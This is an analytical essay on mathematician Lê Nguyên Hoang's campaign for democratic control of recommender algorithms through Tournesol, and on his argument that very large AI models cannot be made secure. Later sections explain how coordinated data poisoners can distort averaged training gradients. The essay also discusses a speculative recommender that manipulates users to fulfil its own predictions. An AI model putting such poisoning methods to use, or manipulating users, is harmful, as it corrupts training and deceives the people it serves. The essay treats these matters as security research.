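# Lê Nguyên Hoang's public case for democratic control of algorithms

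## Who Hoang is and how he reaches the public

Lê Nguyên Hoang, born in 1987, is a mathematician and machine-learning security researcher who created Science4All, a French YouTube channel about mathematics and science. He believes that the algorithms that choose what people see online now shape public life, and that the public should have a say in how they work. He and a few friends built Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), an open-source platform backed by a non-profit association. Volunteers use it to compare YouTube videos, and the platform combines their judgements to produce recommendations. Hoang promotes Tournesol and his case for democratic control of algorithms through videos, a podcast, talks, interviews and books.

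### Training, posts and collaborators

Hoang came to the subject from mathematics. He took an engineering degree at École Polytechnique, near Paris, and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, where he won a best-thesis award. He then worked as a researcher at MIT and at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. On *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, his website's personal page, he describes himself as both a scientist and a science communicator at EPFL.

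Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, lists Hoang as an assistant professor since 2026, in its cybersecurity and cryptography team. He studies ways for many people to build a learning system together that protects sensitive data, withstands misuse and records who influenced it. Those goals are close to Tournesol's requirements, and the school's profile presents Tournesol as part of the research. The profile also mentions feeds on the social network Bluesky that run on Hoang's algorithms, so the project now extends beyond YouTube. He has more recently taken an interest in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user, and in how a hostile party could corrupt such systems through the data they learn from.

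Rachid Guerraoui, Hoang's co-author on one of the books, is a professor at EPFL and heads its distributed computing laboratory. In 2018–2019 he held the yearly visiting chair in computer science at the Collège de France (2019). Distributed computing studies how many machines can work together, and much of it concerns what the reliable machines can still achieve when others fail or send false information. Hoang has the same concern about recommendation algorithms, because many participants have a reason to send them false signals. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in machine-learning security, wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous building site") with Hoang, and the two argue that very large AI models cannot be made secure.

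### Recommender systems and Tournesol

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, each user sees. The philosopher Brown (2026) writes in *Recommended Selves* that these systems determine what a user sees first and next on a platform. On YouTube, they choose the videos on the home page, the column of suggestions and the video that starts when the current one ends.

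No editor could make those choices separately for every viewer, so platforms use software that records what each person clicks and how long they watch. The software uses many such records to predict which available items will get that person to click and watch again. It puts the items with the best predictions at the top and uses what the person does next as new data. This measured activity is called engagement when a platform uses it as the target.

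Engagement is easy to measure, and for a business that sells advertising it is closely tied to income. It is a much poorer guide to what people would choose on reflection. Someone who wants to stop watching celebrity quarrels but watches one more gives the algorithm evidence that they want to see them. Brown similarly complains that behavioural signals carry little information about second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. But Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves better by prompting them to question who they are. Hoang's complaint is more political. He told the technology news site VentureBeat that algorithms built to retain users lean towards sensational, divisive and angering content, even when nobody is deliberately exploiting them.

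Tournesol asks people to judge videos instead of inferring their judgements from clicks. A contributor picks any two YouTube videos they have watched and moves a slider towards the one they would sooner recommend. They can also compare the videos on separate criteria, such as reliability, clear teaching and whether the video deals with something important that viewers can act on. They cannot see how others voted on the pair, and the platform checks their email domain to guard against fake accounts. Software then turns the comparisons into a score for each video. Hoang says the idea grew out of five years of discussions at EPFL about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. He and his friends worked on the platform in their spare time for a year, and in April 2021 they created the Tournesol Association to support it.

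When VentureBeat asked Hoang about the project's limits, he said the main one was "by far" a lack of data. This explains much of his public work, since the platform relies on volunteers' judgements and many people might hear of it through his videos, talks and books. But the volunteers one science communicator recruits will tend to resemble that communicator's audience. VentureBeat also raises the concern that people passionate about a cause may be the most likely to sign up.

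Hoang also has interests of his own in this debate. Polytechnique Insights' short biography, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, names him as president of Tournesol. My Podcast Data, a podcast directory, also lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Calicarpa, a company that sells training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems. Public concern about insecure AI is good for such a business. (The newer Télécom Paris profile places his "entrepreneurship" before the 2026 appointment and does not mention the company, so he may have left it.) He sits on the AI ethics committee of Orange, the French telecoms operator. His most direct interest is as a maker of educational YouTube videos, since a recommender that rewarded clear and reliable teaching would presumably send viewers to people like him. These interests don't refute his arguments, but they are a reason to look closely at his premises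 and at who gets to decide what counts as a good video.

### Science4All and the podcast

Science4All did not begin as a campaign, or even as a channel. Hoang launched it in April 2012 as a website where researchers and enthusiasts could write about science. Many friends promised articles and few delivered, so he wrote most of them himself and found that he loved it. Videos followed, first as short introductions to the articles. Three items from those years give the flavour:

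- a series on general relativity;
- *La Magie des Mathématiques des Classes Préparatoires* (2014), a documentary about the mathematics of the intensive courses that prepare French students for the entrance examinations of the top engineering schools;
- *A Trek through 20th Century Mathematics*, a one-hour talk on the century's greatest ideas in the field.

All three are about mathematics or physics. They matter to Tournesol because they, and the videos after them, built an audience that Hoang could later address about something else. The website once drew 400 visits a day. The French YouTube channel grew far larger. Undated biographies put it at more than 200,000 subscribers, then more than 220,000, and My Podcast Data gives 240,000, with 19 million views. Running a channel also gave Hoang a motive. He told VentureBeat that, as a science YouTuber, he became "extremely concerned" about recommendation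 algorithms and organised trolling.

At EPFL he ran three further channels. Wandida offered miniature online courses, ZettaBytes carried interviews with researchers, and Robustly Beneficial was a podcast on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Hoang repeatedly used the podcast's name in his writing as a standard for algorithms, as in "robustly beneficial recommendation". He referred readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about where effort or money does the most good, to the podcast for a fuller treatment. His comments on the forum are the best record of how he argued in this period.

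Writing on the Forum as len.hoang.lnh, he argued from his readers' own premises. Many of them already feared artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level ability in all areas, because they thought a powerful maximiser is dangerous whatever it maximises. He replied that they should then fear recommenders, because these were the most sophisticated maximisers in existence and had absorbed far more money and computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. To readers who found YouTube's algorithm too simple to worry about, he cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that the great danger is to conclude too early that one understands such a system. He also argued that recommenders are a risk factor, since they draw the attention of billions of people, including the ablest, away from the most pressing problems.

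The first of these is now dated, because developers have since spent enormous sums on language models and the comparison with GPT-3 no longer shows that recommenders lead the field. The third is more robust because it requires only scale and some influence on attention, however sophisticated the algorithm is. Hoang went on to develop it for wider audiences.

As evidence of influence, Hoang cited an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. The company withheld some negative posts from one group of users and some positive posts from another. Within the week, the first group was posting more positive material and the second more negative. Hoang called the intervention minimal and said Facebook withheld a tenth of such posts, but the share ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. He also argued that a redesigned feed would affect people for much longer than a week, and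 that point still holds. However, the experiment measured what people posted over a few days, not what they believed.

He was optimistic about persuading people face to face. He reported that after about half an hour's conversation, essentially everyone he had talked to, from health care workers to AI safety researchers, admitted to having overlooked the problem. This is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because people who agree with an enthusiast in person may do nothing about it afterwards. He also feared that such conversations would not "scale".

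### Talks and interviews

Hoang adapts the opening of his talks to the audience. He gave a talk titled "Tournesol: a solution to AI ethics?" to doctoral students in computing. The abstract, on the SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang* page, starts with social justice, climate change and pandemics. Hoang argues that addressing each of these requires a well-informed public, and therefore recommenders that promote content of public benefit, because recommenders control much of the flow of information. He then presents Tournesol as a possible remedy, describes the obstacles it faces, and ends with how listeners can help.

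Hoang made a more technical case in November 2022, at a conference of mathematicians that Meta organised. In *Security in machine learning*, Hoang (2022) said that companies had deployed machine learning on a planetary scale while the theory of its security lagged behind. He raised concerns about leaks of private data, inputs crafted to fool a trained model, and data poisoning, which means adding harmful or misleading data to a training set to change what a model learns. He spent most of the time on poisoning and on theorems showing that certain defences are impossible. The abstract does not mention Tournesol, but that platform is open to any volunteer, so it has to withstand poisoning.

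With general audiences, Hoang starts with recommendation algorithms. One of his two long interviews on the French podcast *Le Futurologue* opens with the dark side of recommendation AI, then moves to "mute news", his term for important subjects that go unnoticed because recommenders promote others. Only then does it turn to human-level AI, followed by OpenAI, open-source models and whether to pause AI development. The host asks why he concentrates on recommenders. The order of topics reflects his view that the algorithms already on everyone's phone are the first case of the AI problem. The other interview covers polarisation, conspiracy theories and Bitcoin.

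In VentureBeat, Hoang spoke mainly about oversight. He said that outsiders cannot audit the large recommenders, and that neither the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, nor the American bills of the time went far enough. He also rejected the idea that people could simply opt out, because even those who avoid social media live among people who get their information from it. He hoped eventually to persuade large companies to use Tournesol's scores, but admitted that this would be "a huge challenge".

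### The books

Hoang's first book, *La formule du savoir* (in English *The Equation of Knowledge*), is about Bayesianism, the view that rational belief follows the rules of probability. His later books are about algorithms. The easiest of these is *Turing à la plage* ("Turing at the beach"), written with Guerraoui, which Dunod published in June 2020 in a series of holiday reading. It is a little over 200 pages long. The computer scientist Revol (2021) reviewed it in the bulletin of the French computing society and described it as a very accessible introduction to AI that uses the writings of Alan Turing, the English founder of computer science, as a thread.

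The book begins with what an algorithm is and the mechanical and then electronic machines that run them. It then covers Turing's formal definition of an algorithm and the limits it revealed, the growth of computing power, and feats that surprised the public, such as victories at chess and go. A short account of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, leads to a proposal Turing made in 1950. He saw that as tasks get harder, the programs for them grow beyond what a person can write, and he suggested machines that learn instead. Much of the later trouble over control comes from this approach, because nobody writes a learned program line by line, so its makers cannot vouch for its behaviour as they could for a program they wrote themselves. The book then discusses the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, followed by art, creativity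 and algorithms modelled on nature.

The authors leave malicious uses and unforeseen, unwanted side effects until near the end. The publisher's blurb for *Turing à la plage* (Guerraoui and Nguyên Hoang, 2020) gives such worries more weight, and opens by asking whether algorithms will one day dominate humans. The last topic is what Turing called his "heretical theory", which Revol leaves readers to discover. (Turing gave that title to a talk of about 1951, in which he expected machines to take control at some stage.) The question of control here is mostly whether people or machines will have it. Revol reports no proposal about which people should set an algorithm's goals, or by what procedure.

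Revol's review is warm, and her one small reservation concerns a habit of applying results from computer science to everyday life. Her example is a passage the authors quote from the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson wrote that if all such problems were easy to solve, everyone able to appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. Revol finds this perhaps a little excessive, and notes that the authors chose to repeat it. The same step from a theorem to a claim about society matters much more in Hoang's case against large AI models.

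*Le fabuleux chantier*, which he wrote earlier with El Mhamdi for EDP Sciences, is darker. It covers hate speech, addiction, conspiracy theories and political manipulation, as well as research that might make automated information processing beneficial. When Hoang announced the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers objected to its title. He replied at first that he and El Mhamdi apologised for the title in Chapter 1 and asked there for calm discussion. Later he told one critic that "you (and others) have convinced us", and that they had changed it. The title mattered because Hoang wanted to reach people with no background in AI and said he greatly feared what the media might do with the subject, and more people would see the title than read the apology.

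In his comments, he also describes the remedy he and El Mhamdi had in mind. Chapter 5 discussed the opportunities of well-aligned AI at length, and they saw a compelling argument that fighting AI progress was morally wrong, but an equally compelling one on the other side. In Chapter 7 they urged companies like Google and Facebook to organise and coordinate the discussion of AI ethics, and to share their dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code.

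Four years after *Turing à la plage*, Hoang no longer looked to the companies for leadership. In *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms"), Hoang and Fourquet (2024) treat the companies' control of algorithms as the problem. According to the publisher, Tallandier, the book shows how recommenders controlled by multinationals and authoritarian states have gravely weakened democracy and human rights. It also calls the design of more democratic algorithms urgent and promises a "democratic digital transition". The blurb is sales copy, and its claim that these systems aim only to capture attention for profit is stronger than what Hoang told VentureBeat. Even so, Hoang had clearly changed his view of who should fix these harms. *Le fabuleux chantier* had already described them, and the change came between the two books, in the years when he founded Tournesol.

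Hoang's recent writing includes another co-authored book, *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in charge"), which Télécom Paris lists. In December 2025 he contributed a chapter on three philosophical questions about digital democracy to the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*. The contents list from EUR ArTeC (2026), a French graduate school for the arts and technology, places it in a part on the politics of AI, with chapters by Félix Tréguer on AI as an accelerator of capitalist and bureaucratic domination and Pablo Jensen on what AI shares with neoliberalism.

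## The argument that recommender systems are dangerous

Hoang argues that today's recommenders pursue the wrong goal. He wants an aligned recommender, one whose choices serve what people judge good on reflection and not only what holds their attention. In February 2020, he told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that aligning the algorithms already in use should be their top priority (Hoang, 2020, *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*). Ten months later, he made a narrower case in the journal *Frontiers in Communication* (Hoang, 2020, *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*).

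### Moderation and mute news

Platforms often respond to complaints about harmful content by removing items that break their rules. YouTube's chief executive said in June 2020 that the company had taken down 200,000 videos in a campaign against medical misinformation. Hoang was glad that YouTube had consulted health authorities, but he had doubts about removal. Critics call it censorship, and it may feed the conspiracy theories it targets. It can also encourage extreme posts. Tessa Lyons, a product manager at Facebook, said that when the company only removed posts, users aimed for the most extreme content the rules still allowed, because it was more likely to go viral. Facebook then began to recommend posts less as they came closer to breaking the rules. These posts stay online, but fewer people see them, so the people who post them gain less from going to extremes.

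Moderation cannot fix mute news, because there is nothing to take down. An accurate video about a coming epidemic may be available on YouTube while the algorithm shows people something else. Hoang thinks this may be a greater concern than false news. He quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote that censorship in this century works by "flooding people with irrelevant information". To counter mute news, a platform would have to promote good videos on important subjects as well as demote bad ones, and somebody would have to decide which subjects are important.

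In March 2020, Hoang and 38 other French science YouTubers published the same video urging viewers to keep their distance from one another. It drew half a million views on at least 28 channels. He estimated that it saved about ten lives, and that with ten million views it might have saved hundreds. He warned that the estimate deserved "a huge grain of salt", since it rested on guesses, such as that the video persuaded half of the careless people who watched it. He used the example to argue that good videos on widely covered subjects already exist but lack promotion.

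### Four premises

Put in order, Hoang's argument has four premises:

1. Recommenders direct a large share of human attention.
2. Repeated exposure changes what people believe and do.
3. Recommenders that optimise engagement favour divisive or trivial content.
4. Few people work on the problem.

Hoang used YouTube's own numbers to show the scale of attention involved: two billion users, a billion hours of viewing a day, and 70% of views coming from recommendations. The 70% figure comes from a 2018 statement by YouTube's chief product officer. It predates YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos in which the algorithm picks almost everything.

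The figure also doesn't measure how many views the algorithm caused, since someone who clicks on a recommended video might otherwise have searched for it. Hoang estimated that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their reach would grow by 70%. Of every 100 views, the 70 from recommendations would become 140, and the other 30 would stay the same. He left open whether indirect effects would raise or lower the total. But the premise doesn't depend on an exact figure. Even if recommendations accounted for only a third of viewing in 2020, the algorithm chose more than 300 million hours of video a day.

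### Why watch time can mislead

A platform can't directly observe whether a video was worth someone's time, so it maximises something it can count. People usually state the danger as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out when this happens and how bad it gets. They write M = G + ξ, where M is an option's measured value, G is its true value and ξ is the gap between the two. Choosing options with a high M favours those with a high G, but also those with a large ξ. Which effect dominates among the options with the highest M depends on how common extreme gaps are.

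Suppose 1,000 videos have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. For 990 of them, watch time matches value exactly. The other ten, scattered at random, have a hook (say, a quarrel with a promised ending) that adds 15 points of watch time whatever the video's value. Watch time is still a good guide to value across the whole catalogue, with a correlation of about 0.89, and the 100 most-watched videos have an average value of about 9.1. But the ten most-watched are the ten with hooks, and their average value is about 5, no better than a random pick. A recommender picks a handful of videos out of millions, so its choices come from the very top of the list.

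El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for continuous distributions. If the gap follows a normal distribution, extreme gaps are very rare, and the correlation between M and G among the top options fades extremely slowly. If the gap follows a power law, extreme gaps are much more common and the correlation can turn negative. They call this the strong Goodhart's law. In the weak version, further optimisation is merely useless. For thick-tailed gaps, they suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. This threshold is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

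If the gaps are normally distributed, however, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limit is exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is 1/ρ² − 1. A correlation of ρ = 0.99 then allows a selection as narrow as one option in 50 billion. The danger therefore depends on how thick the tails are. They don't measure the tails for watch time, but they argue that feedback loops between an algorithm and its users may thicken them.

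Most of the theorems also assume that the gap is independent of the true value. Under that assumption, even the strong law only eliminates the benefit of selecting. A higher true value always makes a high score more likely, so the selected options are never worse on average than a random draw. Selection can be harmful only if the gap depends on the true value, as it would if hooks were more common on worthless videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the harm grows without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a formalisation that doesn't assume independence.

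Their most relevant result for recommenders comes from a simulation in which an algorithm recommends content, represented by a single number, and the user answers "higher" or "lower". The user's taste starts at 0.2 but drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The designers use a test that underestimates this drift to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differ in how far they move the recommendation after each answer. Across all versions, the test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best true score of any version is 56,539.

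El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this isn't compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. It is also a slightly odd model of addiction, because the "true" score rewards content close to the user's altered taste, and so counts a hooked user as a satisfied one. But it does illustrate that a test that treats users as fixed can miss what the algorithm does to them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also say that reviewers at Google, where one of them then worked, delayed the paper because it mentioned YouTube, though they accepted the same passage about other platforms.

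### Experiments on feeds

The mathematics does not show whether feeds change people. Hoang's main evidence was an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 people in January 2012, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative posts. Each had a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in people's own posts.

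When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small. Only an enormous sample could detect it, even though Facebook was withholding most of the relevant posts from some users. (The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*, because Facebook may not have obtained informed consent or let people opt out.)

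Later experiments measured attitudes directly. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election campaign. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months the researchers found no significant change in polarisation on issues, hostility between parties or political knowledge. The same collaboration with Meta also tried reducing reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

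The experiments that seem to weaken Hoang's argument tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. They could not rule out that earlier exposure had already shaped people's views, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching in both directions. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

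Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people following conservative activist accounts while it was on and continuing to follow them afterwards. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, the co-author Philine Widmer put the shifts in opinion at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. These shifts are small, but Widmer noted that they took only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years.

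In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' exposure to only one kind of content. A browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users who installed it in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight traits, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others for a week. Each of these two changes had its own control group.

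Users who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. The paper compares each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, a figure that depends on how slowly those attitudes change as well as on the feed's effect. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but no difference remained in the survey after the experiment.

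Together, these experiments support a modest version of the premise about exposure. Feeds can shift political attitudes slightly within weeks, and some of the change persists after exposure to the algorithm ends. Nobody has shown that the effects keep growing over years, though users' lasting follows on X could make that happen. Hoang's own examples were mostly about vaccination, diet, charitable giving and habits of thought, which none of these experiments tested.

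The premise about engagement has less support. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that optimizes for engagement would tend to promote politics. But hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, and demoting the hostile posts made no significant difference to how long people stayed or how often they shared and liked posts. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes platforms will change, but they weaken the claim that hostility increases engagement.

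Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, although on Facebook it contained less uncivil content. X's algorithm demoted posts from traditional media. What an engagement-driven feed favours therefore seems to depend on the platform and on what else its owner has designed the algorithm to do. The mute news half of the premise has hardly been tested. Meta's algorithmic feeds showed people less politics and X's showed them less from news organisations, which is roughly what Hoang would predict, but political posts are not the same as posts about important subjects.

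### Recommenders and advanced AI

Hoang made separate arguments for people who worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He posted them when Grimes (2020), in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, invited the Forum to discuss the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

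Hoang's argument that anyone who fears powerful maximisers should fear recommenders rests on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's capability is independent of its purpose. One commenter objected that an AGI can by definition do everything a recommender can and more, so the case for fearing recommenders can't be as strong. Hoang replied that he only meant that people shouldn't judge an algorithm's capability by the simplicity of its task. That is fair, and it removes one reason for thinking recommenders are limited, but his argument also needs a reason to think actual recommenders are powerful, which the thesis doesn't provide.

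The blogger adamShimi tried to supply an argument in early 2021, in *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*. Hoang had told him that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching AGI within about ten years. AdamShimi dismissed the idea at first but came to think it worth discussing, though he still considered it less likely than Hoang did. YouTube had a financial motive to improve the algorithm, 500 hours of new video a minute to train it on, and Google's money and researchers.

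He compared the result to a "Predict-O-Matic", a hypothetical machine that answers questions and learns to make its predictions come true. If a recommender predicts that people want extreme political content and shows it to them, it may create the demand it predicted. He granted that each recommendation is only a weak nudge, but said it reaches an enormous number of people.

The commenters found several problems with this:

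- A system that learns only from past records gains nothing by influencing the future, because it can't change the data that developers score it on. adamShimi answered that reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, would bring the problem back, and that published research had already tried it on YouTube.
- A much larger model might cost more to run than it earned. One commenter guessed that a model a hundred times bigger would have to bring in about thirty times the revenue, then wondered whether that was impossible after all, given how much GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2.
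- YouTube wasn't trying to build an AGI, and a company with as much money that was trying would get there first.

The last objection has held up best, since companies that set out to build general-purpose systems now lead the field. Recommenders could still be dangerous, but the prediction that made Hoang's argument urgent looks wrong.

His argument from ignorance is harder to assess. Nobody can watch even a tiny fraction of what YouTube's algorithm learns from, so he is right that outsiders who call it simple are guessing, but so are people who call it dangerous. Another participant in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* made the point more usefully by listing features that would make trouble hard to spot: very few companies can build such systems, the algorithm chooses among a vast number of possible actions, the company rewards it for effects over a long period, and early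 failures may look like ordinary use.

The remaining danger is distraction, which Hoang called a risk factor, a term he took from the philosopher Toby Ord. His example was a political scandal that holds everyone's attention during a deadly pandemic. Sceptics in the thread cited research suggesting that fake news and "filter bubbles" matter less than people think, and a book by Hugo Mercier arguing that people are less gullible than many assume. These are objections to the claim that feeds deceive people, whereas the distraction argument only requires that feeds occupy them. The attention premise is also the best supported of the four. But Hoang hasn't shown that people would otherwise have spent the time on pandemics, since newspapers and television were also full of scandal and sport.

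### Is the problem neglected?

The remaining premise is that few people work on recommenders. Posting as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang called alignment "extremely neglected" in universities and industry. He also argued that recommenders might be harder to align than AGI, because the people who make content adapt to every change in the algorithm, and because we have to specify the right goal without an AGI to help us. Vendrov and Nixon had urged the Forum to take up the problem, but they thought the most serious objection was that companies would align recommenders anyway.

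Neither view has held up entirely. The feed experiments since then have involved Meta and dozens of academics and have appeared in leading journals, so it is hard to still call the effects of recommenders neglected. But most of that work measures the effects of feeds, and far less of it changes what platforms optimise. Piccardi and colleagues had to build a browser extension to try a different ranking on X.

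Even if all four premises held, they wouldn't make this the "greatest priority cause". A commenter on *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* pointed out that Hoang made the problem plausible without comparing it to any other. Poor countries already have well-understood health measures that don't depend on better algorithms, and campaigns aimed at companies might do more for farm animals than better recommendations would. Hoang noted that measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 and assumed that better information could have prevented a tenth of those deaths. He called that "tens of thousands of lives", but it is 14,000. In his reply to the commenter, he conceded that the impact of recommenders is "very hard to quantify" and cited the Facebook experiment instead.

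## The argument that very large AI models cannot be made secure

A recommender with the right goal could still do harm if outsiders could corrupt what it learns. Hoang and El Mhamdi argue that this danger grows with model size and applies to chatbots as much as to feeds. *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, September 2022) first made the case. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security paper that organises existing results. Hoang and Guerraoui are among the eight authors. Five of the eight worked at EPFL, and three gave Calicarpa, the security company, as an affiliation.

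In May 2023 they revised the paper and renamed it *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They replaced "foundation model" with "large AI model", meaning a model with very many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on huge datasets. They also added ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in the meantime, and toned down some of the language, for example by changing the heading "Differential privacy is flawed" to "Standard differential privacy is not sufficient". Their central argument was still that accuracy and security conflict, so no model can have both the highest accuracy and strong security guarantees. In the abstract they claim only "a compelling case" for this, though both titles suggest a proof.

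### What counts as security

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use "security" to mean that training protects the privacy of the people whose data it uses and withstands data poisoning. Much public discussion of AI security is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a finished model to give harmful answers, but a model that refused every harmful request could still leak an email from its training data. The paper's theorems don't cover jailbreaks, though it mentions them as a sign of how little written instructions to a model guarantee.

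Their standard for privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an algorithm. Let A be the algorithm, x everyone's data, x₋ₙ the same data without user n, and X any set of possible outputs. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of these,

P[A(x) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[A(x₋ₙ) ∈ X] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including someone's data can make an output at most about 7.4 times as likely. For poisoning, Hoang and his coauthors assume that some users may submit anything they like and that the algorithm can't identify those users.

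### From users' text to an average

The argument starts with the source of the training data. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have roughly 10 trillion by the paper's estimate. In a decade, a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce a hundred times as much text as those books. Developers who want more data therefore turn to text that nobody has vetted. Half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model came from social media conversations, and another 27% from webpages.

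El-Mhamdi and colleagues then argue that accurate models have to memorise much of this text, which takes a great many parameters. They borrow an estimate from Turing, who noted that the human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If conversation needs only 1% of them, a model would need 10¹³ parameters. They admit this is an oversimplification. The number of parameters is also called the model's dimension, d.

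The people who write the text also differ from one another, which the paper calls heterogeneity. For example, some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer, and others with Serena Williams. A model that captures these differences learns about individuals, which threatens their privacy. Large differences among honest people also make a malicious contributor harder to spot.

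At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each user's data. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to fit those data better. The algorithm then averages the gradients and uses the result to update the model. Secure training therefore seems to require secure mean estimation, which means estimating an average without exposing anyone's contribution or letting false contributions distort it.

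Even if everyone wrote in the same way, honest users' gradients would be far apart because each user supplies only a limited sample. If a model has d parameters and each coordinate of the gradient varies between data points with a standard deviation of σ, the average gradient from a user with m data points will typically be a distance of σ√(d/m) from the true mean. With σ = 1 and m = 10,000, this error is 10 for a model with 1 million parameters and 100 for one with 100 million.

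A defence that rejects distant contributions must therefore tolerate distances of about 100 in the larger model, or it will reject honest users' contributions. Poisoners can all push that far in the same direction, while honest errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. If 10 out of 1,000 contributors each send a vector 100 units long in the same direction, they shift the average by 1. An honest user's error in that direction is typically about 0.01.

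### Two lower bounds

A lower bound proves that no method can do better than a certain error on every possible input. The privacy bound in the paper concerns N users who each hold a vector of d numbers with a length of at most Δ. For any (ε, δ)-differentially private method, there is some set of vectors for which the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true average is at least

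C · s(ε, δ) · d · Δ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴).

Here C is a constant and s is a positive function that never decreases as the privacy requirement gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound then grows like d²/N², so an accurate estimate needs far more users than the model has parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need more users than there are people on Earth.

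The poisoning bound assumes that f of the N users are poisoners. No method can guarantee that the squared distance between its estimate and the honest users' average will always be at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²).

In the proof, 100 users each report a number between −90 and 90, and 10 of them are poisoners. Ninety users report −90 and ten report 90. If the ten who report 90 are the poisoners, the honest average is −90. If the poisoners are among the ninety instead, the honest average is −70. The method receives the same reports in both cases and has to give the same answer, so in one of them it will be wrong by at least 10.

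For a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error can't be guaranteed to fall below 10⁶, which corresponds to a distance of 1,000. They assume that honest vectors can be a million units long, so the error is a thousandth of that length. The damage this does depends on whether the error is spread thinly over all the parameters or concentrated in a direction that changes what the model does.

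### How far the bounds reach

The step from averages to language models is argued, not proved. In one simple learning problem, the best model is exactly the average of the users' vectors, so a method that could solve every learning problem securely would also have to estimate averages securely. This rules out a universal method, but training a language model is one particular problem and might be easier. In a footnote to the first version, the authors accept that the result may not apply to some models, though they see no clear reason why transformers, the design behind most language models, would be an exception. They also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients, but it covers only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks.

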